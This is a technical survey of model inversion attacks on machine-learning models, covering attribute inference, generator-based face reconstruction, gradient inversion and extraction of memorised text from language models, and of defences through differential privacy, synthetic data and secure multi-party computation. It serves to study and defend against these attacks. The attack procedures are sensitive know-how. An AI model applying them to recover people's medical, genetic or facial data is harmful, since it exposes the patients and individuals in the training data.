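# Secure multi-party computation and synthetic data as safeguards against model inversion in deployed AI systems

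## What model inversion recovers and who is in a position to do it

Model inversion reconstructs private data from a trained machine-learning model, from its outputs, or from the values that computers exchange while training or running it. A model is a function with many adjustable parameters, and training fits those parameters to examples. When the examples are medical records or photographs of faces, traces of them remain in the parameters and in the model's answers. Research on model inversion began in 2014 with a model for dosing a blood thinner and later turned to face recognition. Closely related work now studies large language models. Safeguards against model inversion include secure multi-party computation, which lets machines compute on data and models they cannot read, and synthetic data, which replaces real records with artificial ones before training.

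### A hospital and its diagnostic model

Suppose a hospital and two others jointly train a model to diagnose lung disease. The first hospital offers the model as a service, running it on a machine rented from a cloud company. A clinic elsewhere sends a chest X-ray and a few entries from the patient's record, including a genetic marker, and gets back a diagnosis with a confidence score for each disease. Private data can leak from this arrangement in four ways.

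An insurer with an account on the service has a former patient's X-ray, age and diagnosis from a claim, but not their genetic marker. It queries the model once with each possible marker and checks which answer fits the diagnosis. This is attribute inference, the form of model inversion that infers one unknown attribute of a person whose other attributes are known.

A thief who copies the model's parameters can go further and search for an X-ray that the model assigns to a chosen disease with near certainty. The search may produce a typical example of that disease or, less often, something close to an actual training image. How much harm a typical example does depends on what the classes are. A generic picture of pneumonia doesn't identify any patient, but in a face recognition model each class is one person, so a typical example shows that person's face.

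The other two routes do not need a finished model. During joint training, the three hospitals send each other updates computed from their own patients' records, and gradient inversion reconstructs those records from the updates. Input reconstruction recovers the X-ray of a patient being diagnosed from the values the model computes while processing it, even if that patient was never in anyone's training data.

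The term "model inversion" has narrower and wider senses. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, reserves it for the reconstruction of class-typical examples and lists attribute inference and the reconstruction of specific records separately. The guide maps all three to a single entry, "reconstruction", in the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The wider sense suits a hospital better, because exposure matters to its patients whichever technique is used.

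### Attribute inference

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term model inversion in a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. An international consortium had gathered patient records from 21 sites in nine countries and fitted a linear regression that predicts dose from age, height, other medicines and genotype. Researchers commonly publish such models while keeping the records private. Fredrikson and colleagues asked whether someone who had the model and knew a patient's dose and background could work backwards to the patient's genotype.

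Their attacker needs only to query the model. He also knows how common each genotype is and how large the model's errors usually are, both of which studies tend to publish. He completes the patient's record with each candidate value $v$ in turn, runs the model $f$ on the completed record, and picks the value

$$\hat v = \arg\max_v \; p(v)\cdot \Pr[\,y \mid f(v, x)\,]$$

where $x$ stands for the attributes he knows, $y$ for the patient's real outcome and $p(v)$ for the prior, the share of people who have value $v$. The second factor is the probability of the real outcome given what the model predicts for $v$. For a linear regression it comes from a bell curve around the prediction, so a candidate that would make the model badly wrong about this patient's dose scores low. If other attributes are missing too, the attacker adds up the scores over all their possible values.

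Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the patient carries the marker. Thirty per cent of people do, so the priors are 0.3 for "carrier" and 0.7 for "non-carrier". The model assigns the patient's actual diagnosis a probability of 0.9 for a carrier and 0.2 for a non-carrier. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for "carrier" and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "non-carrier". Dividing 0.27 by their sum, 0.41, gives a posterior probability of about 0.66 that the patient is a carrier. Without the model, the insurer would have guessed "non-carrier", which now has only a 34 per cent chance of being right.

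The rule minimises the attacker's expected error if the attacker does not know how the attributes are correlated and so treats them as independent. The rule can perform much worse when they are strongly correlated. On the warfarin data, the attack guessed the VKORC1 genotype correctly up to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for always guessing the most common genotype. That was about five points short of a model fitted directly to predict the genotype from the same records. The attack cannot recover an attribute that the output hardly depends on, and for CYP2C9 it did no better than the 75 per cent achieved by always guessing the most common variant. The directly fitted model did no better either.

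Fredrikson and colleagues also ran the VKORC1 attack on patients whose records were not used in training, and it was about three points less accurate on them. This gap persisted over 100 random splits of the data, but it is small compared with the attack's 22-point gain over guessing. Most of what the attacker learned was a fact about warfarin and genes that holds for everybody. A population inference is a correct guess that rests on general patterns like this one and would work even if the person were absent from the data, so removing a patient's record does not protect that patient from it.

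Other models leak much more about the people who contributed to them. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart studied decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys and hosted on BigML, a marketplace for models. They distinguished black-box access, in which the attacker sees only a model's answers to queries, from white-box access, in which he holds the model's description or parameters. With the 2014 attack, he would wrongly conclude almost 60 per cent of the time that a respondent had watched pornography in the past year. But as a convenience, BigML's downloadable trees also listed how many training records had followed each branch. An attack that used those counts produced no false positives for people in the training data and was significantly less precise for people outside it, so this leak did concern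 the respondents themselves.

### Images

An attacker can try every possible value of a gene with three variants, but not every possible image of a face, which in the 2015 study had 10,304 pixel values. Fredrikson and colleagues instead used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the pixels to raise the model's confidence in the chosen name. With a name and access to the simplest of their three face recognition models, they produced blurred portraits that online workers could match to the right person in a line-up more than 80 per cent of the time.

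This method failed at first on deep networks. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) tested it on three deep face recognition models, and an independent classifier recognised none of the resulting images as the target. The images were meaningless patterns, but the attacked models labelled every one as the target. Most images that a deep network labels as a given person don't look like faces, so an unguided search ends up with a meaningless pattern.

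Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to restrict the search to realistic faces, and for that they needed only public photographs. On these they trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which a generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image, while a discriminator $D$ scores how real an image looks. The attacker then searches over latent codes instead of pixels:

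$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; \big[-D(G(z))\big] + \lambda\,\big[-\log T_c(G(z))\big]$$

Here $T_c$ is the probability that the target model gives to class $c$, the person under attack. The term with $D$ penalises unrealistic images. The other term, the identity term, is small when the target model gives that person a high probability. Its weight relative to the realism term is $\lambda$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 100. At each step the attacker generates an image, feeds it to the target model, computes the loss, and follows the gradient back through both networks to adjust $z$. The attacker runs 1,500 steps from each of five random starts and keeps the $z$ with the lowest identity loss.

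In the attack on the strongest of the three face models, the independent classifier identified the right person in 46 per cent of the reconstructions and ranked the right person among its top five matches in 76 per cent. No one in the public photographs was in the private training set. As a control, Zhang and colleagues also generated faces from the public data alone. These scored zero, so the identifying features must have come from the target model.

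Zhang and colleagues also attacked a model that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays. A second classifier recognised the intended disease in 71 per cent of the reconstructed images, compared with 14 per cent for the older method. Because the classes were diseases rather than patients, this result does not mean that anyone recovered a particular patient's scan, and it is less alarming for the hospital than it looks. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) also reports improved results on both faces and chest X-rays.

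Zhang and colleagues also proved that the more a model's accuracy depends on a sensitive feature, the closer an ideal attacker can come to the true distribution of that feature given the label. For example, the more a diagnostic model's accuracy depends on a genetic marker, the more the model can help an attacker guess that marker. This makes it hard to prevent inversion without losing accuracy.

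Researchers now treat the attack in *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) as standard. Earlier versions required a generator tailored to the target model, or at least public images very like the private ones. This attack has three stages and uses a ready-made face generator, StyleGAN2.

1. *Selection of starting points.* The attacker draws about 2,000 random latent codes, generates an image from each, and keeps the 200 to which the target model gives the highest scores for the chosen person.
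2. *Optimisation.* The attacker adjusts each code by gradient descent, cropping the image at random before every query so that the result does not hinge on one exact arrangement of pixels. The usual identity loss, cross-entropy, stops giving useful gradients once the model is confident, so Struppek and colleagues substitute a distance from hyperbolic geometry, the Poincaré distance, which goes on giving them.
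3. *Selection of results.* By now nearly every image scores close to 1, good or bad. The attacker applies 100 random crops to each and keeps the 50 images whose scores hold up best, on the reasoning that a real likeness survives cropping and a fluke does not.

Struppek and colleagues dropped the realism term, and with it the discriminator, because the discriminator pulls images towards the public photographs and away from the private ones. Restoring it lowered accuracy from 94 to 79 per cent, and leaving out the last stage lowered it almost as much. In a direct comparison on photographs of actors, with a generator trained on differently framed pictures, their attack reached 88 per cent, against 62 for the method of Wang and colleagues and 13 for that of Zhang and colleagues. Producing 200 images took about five minutes on one graphics processor. Even with a generator trained only on faces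 in works of art, the attack reached 75 per cent on one set of target photographs, though only 37 on another.

These numbers have kept rising without any new idea of comparable size. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured a success rate of 86 per cent for the Plug & Play attack on an undefended face model. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, then changed only the loss function and the learning rate, which raised the success rate against undefended models from 82 to 97 per cent on the actors' photographs and from 46 to 70 per cent on a harder set of celebrities. Any published success rate is thus a lower bound on what a model leaks to a strong attacker. All the generator-based attacks above need gradients from the target model, so they assume white-box access, and Struppek and colleagues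 left open whether anything comparable works through queries alone.

### Memorised text

A language model gives very high probability to a passage it has memorised, so a suitable prompt may bring the passage out word for word, with no search over latent codes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, commonly of 50 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), prompts the model with the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the exact suffix. An attacker who lacks the training text has to generate many candidates and pick out the genuine ones, and *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) examines how well tests for training membership do this. Ahmed (2026), in *Extracting books from production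 language models*, recovered text from in-copyright books through four commercial services despite their safety measures. Failure to extract a passage does not show that it was absent from the training data or that the model did not memorise it. As *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out, models do not memorise all their training data, and a given procedure cannot extract everything they have memorised. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, class extraction with inversion and membership inference as attacks that lead from a model back to its data. For a hospital that trains a language model on clinical notes, extraction is the nearest equivalent of recovering an actual training image.

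### Updates and intermediate values

An update can reveal the record behind it, and the simplest example is a single layer of a network. The layer computes $Wx + b$ from an input $x$, with weights $W$ and offsets $b$. Training on one record produces a gradient $d$ for each offset, and the gradients for the weights attached to that offset are $d$ times the entries of $x$. If the record is (2, 5) and $d$ is 0.1, the participant sends 0.2 and 0.5 for the weights and 0.1 for the offset. Anyone who sees the update can recover the record by dividing the weight gradients by the offset gradient. Real updates average over many records and involve many layers, so division no longer suffices, and the attacker has to search for inputs whose gradients match the observed ones. Training schemes that divide the network among machines expose a different quantity, the activations passed between them. *A Survey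 on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs training text from these activations.

Input reconstruction also uses activations, but those produced while the model is in use. A hospital might run the first layers of its model on its own premises and send only the intermediate values to the cloud, believing that nobody can read an X-ray in that form. An attacker who can run the same first layers on their own images can collect pairs of images and intermediate values, then train a second network to turn the values back into images. Posit (2020), a maker of statistical software, published a tutorial that demonstrates an attack from this position. The tutorial is weak evidence of how well the method works on large modern models, but it shows that an attacker can recover images from unencrypted intermediate values that a person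 could not read.

### Who sees what

Which of these attacks a person can attempt depends on where in the system that person stands.

| Observer | In the hospital's case | What the observer sees | What the observer can attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the machine that runs the model | The cloud company | Queries, intermediate values and answers; usually the parameters too | Reading queries outright, or input reconstruction if only part of the model runs there; every attack open to a holder of the parameters |
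| Fellow participants in training, or the server that coordinates them | The two partner hospitals | Each version of the shared model and, unless a protocol hides them, the others' updates | Gradient inversion; membership inference |
| Querying client | A clinic, an insurer | Answers to queries of its own choosing, often with confidence scores | Attribute inference; membership inference; extraction of memorised text |
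| Anyone who obtains the parameters | A thief, or the public if the hospital releases the model | The whole model, with gradients and unlimited queries | Image reconstruction with a generator, and everything a client can do |
| Recipient of a released dataset | A research group | The records themselves, real or synthetic | Matching records to known people; attribute and membership inference |

The rows are not strictly separate. A client who sends enough queries can train a copy of the model on the answers, and Kiribuchi and colleagues describe such theft as a stepping stone to attacks on the training data. Clients also differ in how much they can see. *Exploring Privacy-Preserving Techniques on Synthetic Data* (Slokom, de Wolf and Larson, 2023) studies a government institute that wants to let outsiders query a model that predicts who is likely to move house, and to publish the distribution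 of each attribute alongside it. The institute might also release a table of the model's errors. The warfarin attack needs exactly these inputs, so any inventory of what a client sees should include the accompanying statistics.

Studies differ in whom they count as an attacker, so the conclusions of one may not apply to another. Fredrikson and colleagues explicitly excluded malicious service providers from their 2015 paper, while Struppek and colleagues included them among those who might obtain a model.

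### Measuring and bounding a leak

Differential privacy is the standard way to put a mathematical limit on what a release reveals about one person. Let $K$ be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and outputs a model, a table or a new dataset. In the form that Fredrikson and colleagues give, $K$ satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in at most one row and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

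$$\Pr[K(D_1)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D_2)\in S].$$

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one patient's row can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 5 it is 148, which is a weak guarantee. The bound holds whatever else the attacker knows. Many practical methods satisfy a slightly weaker version, which adds a second number, δ, as a small allowance for outcomes that break the bound.

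For neural networks, the usual method is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. At each step, the trainer computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and scales down any whose length exceeds a fixed limit, so that no single example can change the model much. The trainer then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the parameters. More noise gives a smaller ε and usually a less accurate model.

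The definition most directly rules out membership inference, which is deciding whether a given record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes the basic version, in which the attacker has the record and black-box access to the target model, and trains a second model to distinguish the target's behaviour on inputs it was trained on from its behaviour on other inputs. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if the dataset covers only patients with one disease. More often, testers use membership inference as a proxy for other leaks, because a model that reveals whether a record was in its training data may also reveal other information.

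Average accuracy is a poor measure of such an attack. Suppose a tester has 10,000 training records and 10,000 others, and sets the attack so strictly that it wrongly labels only 10 of the others as members, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If it correctly identifies 500 training records at that setting, its overall accuracy is about 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, yet it has exposed 500 people and about 98 per cent of its "member" labels are correct. Testers therefore report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, here 5 per cent at 0.1 per cent. Differential privacy limits the true-positive rate. If $S$ is the set of outputs that lead the attacker to say "member", the definition implies that the true-positive rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate. With ε = 1, the attack in the example could have identified no more than about 27 training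 records on average.

Even a strict rate over randomly chosen records can miss the worst cases, because models tend to leak most about unusual people. Testers therefore add unusual records, called canaries, to the training data and measure how readily the trained model reveals them. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* reports that such planted text leaks more when it appears more often in the training data.

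Differential privacy is not designed to prevent population inference, and does not. A model can learn the link between a gene and a dose whether or not any one patient takes part. Two experiments with inversion attacks seem to disagree about how much this matters. In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues found that at ε of 1 or below the attack did no better on training patients than on others, and little better than guessing on anyone. But in their simulated clinical trials, models with ε up to 5 gave such poor doses that the risk of death and other bad outcomes rose to as much as 1.26 times that under ordinary fixed dosing, because the noise had obscured the medical pattern as well as the personal traces. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, trained models of handwritten digits with DP-SGD and still recovered recognisable digits from them at ε = 0.1.

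The digits are consistent with the guarantee, because what a "7" looks like is a general pattern that thousands of records share. The result is still a warning about face recognition, where the general pattern of a class is one person's face. A claim of differential privacy is hard to assess without knowing whether it covers a single record or a person. If the guarantee covers single photographs and a person contributed 30 of them, the protection for that person weakens from a factor of $e^{0.1}$ to $e^{3}$, about 20.

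### The two safeguards

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of protocols that let several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only its output. Applied to a trained model, it gives secure inference, which hides the clinic's X-ray and usually the hospital's parameters from the machines doing the computing. For instance, each machine may hold only random-looking pieces of them. Wang and Luan note that MPC is also used for training. In the hospital's case, it is meant to protect against the cloud company and, during training, the partner hospitals. Its security depends on assumptions about who colludes and who follows the protocol. MPC has no effect on the insurer's attack, because a correct protocol returns the same answers as before, including the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 in the worked example.

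Synthetic data are used earlier, before the diagnostic model is trained. The hospital fits a generator, which is a statistical or neural model, to its patient records and draws artificial records from it. It then trains the diagnostic model on those, or gives them to the research group in place of the originals. Slokom and colleagues distinguish fully synthetic data, where every record is artificial, from partially synthetic data, which include some original material. An attacker who inverts the resulting model learns about the patients only indirectly, but may still learn a lot, since the generator was trained on real records and can memorise them like any other model. Only a generator built with differential privacy has a bound on how much it passes on. Good synthetic data are useful for training because they preserve the link between marker and disease, but the insurer exploits that same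 link. Synthetic data also do not protect a patient whose X-ray is submitted as a query once the model is in service, because the model has to process the real image.

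## Running a model under secure multi-party computation

Most systems for secure inference use secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces, called shares, that reveal it only when someone combines enough of them. The clinic sends each share of the X-ray to a different computer, and the hospital can do the same with the model's weights. The computers then compute each layer of the network using only the shares.

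### Choosing the parties

Every such protocol assumes that certain parties will not pool what they see. In the simplest arrangement, the two parties are the client and the model's owner. *SecureRouter* (2026), a system for speeding up private language-model queries, gives one share to the user and the other to the model provider. The clinic then does not have to trust any third party, but its own computer must take part in the whole computation.

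To avoid that burden, the clinic can send its shares to two servers run by different organisations. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which predicts how strongly a secret candidate drug binds to a protein and won an international competition. Like most fast two-server systems, it needs a dealer, a machine that prepares random numbers in advance and never receives any input. A server that colluded with the dealer could recover the data, so a third organisation has to run the dealer.

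Three servers can also work without a dealer, provided no two of them collude. *SIGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that places a model for reading brain-tumour scans on three cloud servers in this way. Adding parties slows the computation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), one small neural network took 0.47 seconds with two parties and 1.8 seconds with four, excluding network delay.

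Renting two machines from the same cloud company does not meet the non-collusion assumption. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, point out that non-collusion is hard to guarantee when all the servers are in one place or run by one provider. They therefore treat long-distance connections as the normal case, and distance greatly affects cost.

### Encoding and sharing numbers

Neural networks compute with fractions, while secret sharing works on whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, the modulus. Fixed-point encoding turns fractions into whole numbers by multiplying them by a power of two and rounding. Pentyala and colleagues use $2^{16}$, so 1.5 becomes 98,304, and they compute modulo $2^{64}$, with the upper half of the range representing negative numbers. Multiplying two encoded values also multiplies their scales, so the servers must divide by $2^{16}$ after every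 product. Each server can do this on its own share, but this introduces an error in the last digit and a very small chance of a large error. On average, the secure predictions differed from the ordinary model's by 0.015 per cent.

Suppose the clinic wants to share the number 7 between servers A and B, using a modulus of 101. It draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 58, and sends it to A. It sends 50 to B, because 58 + 50 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. Each share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, whatever the secret is. The clinic shares the number 3 in the same way, sending 90 to A and 14 to B.

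To add the two secrets, each server adds its own shares. A gets 58 + 90 = 148, which is 47 modulo 101, and B gets 50 + 14 = 64. These add up to 111, or 10 modulo 101. The servers can do this without exchanging messages, and they can multiply a secret by a public number the same way.

Multiplying two secrets is harder, because the product includes A's share of one number times B's share of the other, and neither server holds both. The standard remedy is a Beaver triple: random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$, which the dealer shares between the servers beforehand. The servers subtract $a$ from $x$ and $b$ from $y$ on their shares and reveal the differences $d$ and $e$ to each other. The product then follows from

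$$xy = (a+d)(b+e) = c + d\,b + e\,a + d\,e.$$

| Quantity | Server A's share | Server B's share | Value modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 58 | 50 | 7 |
| $y$ | 90 | 14 | 3 |
| $a$ | 60 | 46 | 5 |
| $b$ | 30 | 73 | 2 |
| $c = ab$ | 25 | 86 | 10 |
| $d = x - a$, which both servers learn | 99 | 4 | 2 |
| $e = y - b$, which both servers learn | 60 | 42 | 1 |
| $xy$ | 46 | 76 | 21 |

Server A computes 25 + 2 × 30 + 1 × 60 + 2 × 1 = 147, which wraps to 46. Server B leaves out the last term, which only one server should add, and computes 86 + 2 × 73 + 1 × 46 = 278, which wraps to 76. The two shares add up to 122, which wraps to 21.

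Revealing $d$ and $e$ leaks nothing about the inputs, because $a$ and $b$ are random and unknown to both servers. This holds only if the servers use each triple once. If the same $a$ masked two different inputs, subtracting one revealed value from the other would give the difference between the inputs. Every multiplication of two secrets therefore uses up a fresh triple, which somebody has to generate, deliver and store.

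The main alternative, 2-out-of-3 replicated sharing, avoids triples by giving three servers overlapping pieces. For example, 7 can be split into 20, 30 and 58, and 3 into 40, 50 and 14. Server 1 receives the first and second pieces of each number, server 2 the second and third, and server 3 the third and first. The product of the two secrets is the sum of nine small products, and the overlaps let each server compute three of them. Server 1 computes 20 × 40 + 30 × 40 + 20 × 50 = 3,000, which wraps to 71. The other two servers get 73 and 79 in the same way, and 71 + 73 + 79 = 223, which again wraps to 21. Each server then adds a random mask to its result, with the three masks chosen to cancel out, and sends the masked result to one neighbour, so each server again holds two pieces. This needs one short message per server and no dealer, but any two servers together hold all three pieces and can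 read everything.

### Linear layers

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If the weights are public, each server runs the layer on its own share of the data, without sending anything. If the weights are secret too, every product involves two secrets, so the servers need triples for whole matrices.

Public weights make secure inference much more efficient, but they leave the model open to inversion, because anyone who holds the parameters can run the image reconstruction attacks described earlier. A system with public weights therefore protects the patient whose X-ray is submitted as a query, but not the patients in the training data. A hospital that wants to protect both has to secret-share the weights as well as the query.

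The fastest published results mostly leave the weights public. Pentyala and colleagues followed the competition's rules, under which only the drug was secret, and each of their servers sends 0.5 megabytes per prediction in 37 rounds of messages. Keeping the protein and the weights secret as well would raise this to 41.5 megabytes and 90 rounds. Some of that increase comes from hiding the protein, so the comparison overstates the overhead of hiding the weights alone, but it shows how much a reported speed can depend on what the system hides.

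### Comparisons, softmax and GELU

The non-linear functions between the linear layers cause much of the overhead. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A server cannot tell from its own share whether a number is negative. For instance, suppose the shares are added modulo 256 and A holds 201. The secret is 5 if B holds 60, but 251, which stands for −5, if B holds 50.

The older solution converts the shares into shares of individual binary digits and adds them up digit by digit. For 64-bit numbers, the simplest version takes about 64 rounds of messages. A newer method, function secret sharing, does most of the work during preparation.

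1. The dealer draws a random mask, say 100, and gives each server a share of it. It also gives each server a key. Each key looks random by itself, but together the two keys encode the test "is this number smaller than the mask?"
2. The servers add the mask to the secret and reveal the sum to each other. For −5 they see 251 + 100 = 351, which wraps to 95. For 5 they would see 105. Either number looks random to someone who does not know the mask.
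3. Each server applies its key to the revealed number and gets a share of the answer. Since 95 is smaller than 100, subtracting the mask would take the result below zero, so the secret is negative. With 105 it would not. (The full rule also takes account of the leading binary digits of the mask and the sum.)
4. The servers multiply the secret by a shared bit that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 otherwise.

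A ReLU of this kind takes three rounds, regardless of how many values the layer has. In the drug-binding model, a single prediction involves about 2.6 million multiplications and additions in the linear layers, plus 12,624 comparisons. The comparisons account for all the traffic during the computation, because the linear layers need no messages. Replacing digit-by-digit comparison with function secret sharing cut the time per prediction from 219 to 10 milliseconds.

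Language models also use functions that additions and multiplications alone cannot compute exactly. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. To do this, it finds the largest score, computes an exponential for each entry and performs a division. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU. Layer normalisation requires a square root and a division.

Secure systems approximate these functions, usually by cutting the input range into intervals and using a simple polynomial on each. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) automates this. The servers reveal a masked input and use a pair of keys to get shares of the coefficients for the right interval, without either server learning which interval it is. They then evaluate the polynomial with triples. On standard language tasks, accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary inference.

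In Sigma, the leading earlier system of this type, non-linear functions and rescaling took 56 per cent of the computing time on BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters. The new method reduced that share to 42 per cent on current graphics processors.

Developers can also change the model to suit the cryptography. Pentyala and colleagues halved the number of channels in the part of the network that processes the drug and moved capacity to the part that processes the public protein, which needs no secure computation. Their model has 0.8 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the reference model, and is about as accurate. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) describes a method that stores numbers in only 1 to 4 bits, which reduces traffic by a factor of at least 885 compared with CrypTen, a widely used MPC library. The method processes 128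 tokens within 4 seconds on a fast local network. Such changes need testing on the hospital's own data, because accuracy can fall more on rare diseases than on average.

### Returning the answer, and what "secure" means

After the last layer, each server sends its share of the result to the clinic, which adds the shares to recover the diagnosis without revealing it to the servers.

Cryptographers define the security of this process by simulation. Suppose the parties hold inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and party $i$ should learn only the output $f_i(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Party $i$'s view consists of its input, its own random choices and every message it receives. A protocol that computes $f$ correctly is private against party $i$ if there is an efficient algorithm $S_i$, the simulator, such that for all inputs

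$$S_i\big(x_i,\, f_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big) \;\approx\; \mathrm{view}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage. Party $i$ could therefore have simulated everything it saw using only its own input and output, so it learned nothing more from the messages. If several parties might collude, the same condition must hold for their combined view.

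In the multiplication above, server A received two numbers from B, 4 and 42. A simulator that is not given 7 or 3 can imitate them by drawing two random numbers from 0 to 100. For the clinic, the simulator receives the diagnosis as an input, so the definition does not protect against what someone can infer from the diagnosis itself. The servers also learn the size of the computation. In the drug-binding system, this includes the number of queries in a batch and the length of the input, which the drug's owner pads to a fixed size to hide the true length.

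### Servers that break the rules

The definition above covers semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see. Malicious parties may deviate from the protocol in any way. In the example, server B could report 77 instead of 76, and the clinic would read 22 instead of 21 with no way of noticing, an error that could change a diagnosis in a real system.

Protocols with malicious security are slower because they add checks that let the honest parties detect cheating and stop. Zhou, Tofigh and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Machine Learning*, also describe an intermediate model, the covert adversary, which cheats only when the gain outweighs the risk of getting caught. They consider this the most realistic description of companies. They distinguish protocols that need more than half of the parties to be honest from protocols that do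 not. Replicated sharing among three servers needs an honest majority.

The semi-honest assumption fits a cloud company that keeps to its contract but might look through its logs, or an intruder who copies one server's memory, but not an intruder who takes over the server and changes its software. The main speed figures below all assume semi-honest parties, so a hospital worried about an intruder changing the software should expect slower performance.

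### Mixing in homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The clinic encrypts the X-ray, the hospital's server runs the model on the encrypted image, and only the clinic can decrypt the result. This removes the need for a second server and for messages between the layers. The weights can stay unencrypted on the hospital's own server, but a hospital that rents the server would expose them to the cloud company.

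The drawback of fully homomorphic encryption is the amount of computation it requires. The scheme that most encrypted machine-learning systems use can only add and multiply, so every other function must be approximated by a polynomial. Each operation also adds a little noise to the encrypted values, which the server must regularly remove with a computationally heavy procedure called bootstrapping. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, nevertheless ran all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter language model on a 128-token input with a single H100 graphics processor.

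Hybrid systems use homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and MPC for the rest, which suits a setup where the client and the model's owner are the only parties. BOLT and BumbleBee, two well-known systems for language models, work this way. *ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that converting data between the two adds complexity and that the MPC part still needs a lot of communication. It uses homomorphic encryption throughout, replaces softmax with the simpler sigmoid function, and reports that this change needs no retraining.

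### What it costs

Early systems handled small image classifiers. SecureML (2017) used two servers and introduced the method in which each server rescales its own shares. Delphi (2020) moved the homomorphic encryption into a preparatory phase, and Cheetah (2022) made the encrypted linear layers more efficient. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that XONN, another system from this period, ran up to 37 times faster than SecureML by restricting weights and activations to the values −1 and 1.

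In 2023 PUMA became the first system to run a language model with 7 billion parameters under secure multi-party computation. It used three semi-honest servers and took about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for hosted language models. BumbleBee uses only two parties and takes about eight minutes per token on a model of the same size, according to *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026).

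More recent systems are much faster, but most papers report figures for the online phase, which starts when the servers receive the shares of a query. The offline phase, in which a dealer or the servers prepare triples and keys, often takes longer. In the table, "local" means a connection of 1 gigabyte per second with almost no delay, and "long-distance" means 70 megabytes per second with a delay of 70 milliseconds per round trip.

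| Source | Model and input | Hardware | Data per query | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentyala and colleagues | Drug-binding model, 0.8 million parameters, in batches of 64 | Two workstations with H100 processors, link of over 1 gigabit per second | 0.5 MB from each server | 8 to 9 milliseconds online |
| Huang and colleagues, digit-by-digit comparison | ResNet-50, an image classifier with 26 million parameters, one image | One A6000 processor per server | Not given | Local 2.5 seconds, long-distance 59 seconds, both with preparation |
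| Huang and colleagues, function secret sharing | The same | The same | About 10 GB of keys | Local 1 second online, 15 with preparation; long-distance 18 and 168 seconds |
| Ma and colleagues | BERT-base, 128 tokens | Two RTX PRO 6000 processors | 0.9 GB from each server, 14 GB of keys | 1.15 seconds online |
| Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | The same | 134 GB of keys, traffic not given | 8.9 seconds online |

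With ResNet-50, the closest match to the hospital's model, a diagnosis takes two or three seconds on a local network and about a minute when the servers are far apart. A minute is still acceptable for an X-ray that a doctor will read later in the day. Function secret sharing is faster in the online phase, but digit-by-digit comparison is faster on both networks when preparation time is included. Homomorphic encryption would take an estimated 164 seconds on any of these networks, and its largest layer would need more memory than a single graphics processor has.

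Large batches make better use of the network because all the queries in a batch share the same rounds of messages. Huang and colleagues handled 51 times as many BERT-base queries per second by processing 128 together, using digit-by-digit comparison over a fast long-distance link. The 9 milliseconds per drug prediction is likewise an average over a batch, and a single query would take longer. The dealer needed another 78 seconds to prepare a batch of 512 predictions, or about 150 milliseconds each, which is more than 15 times the online time.

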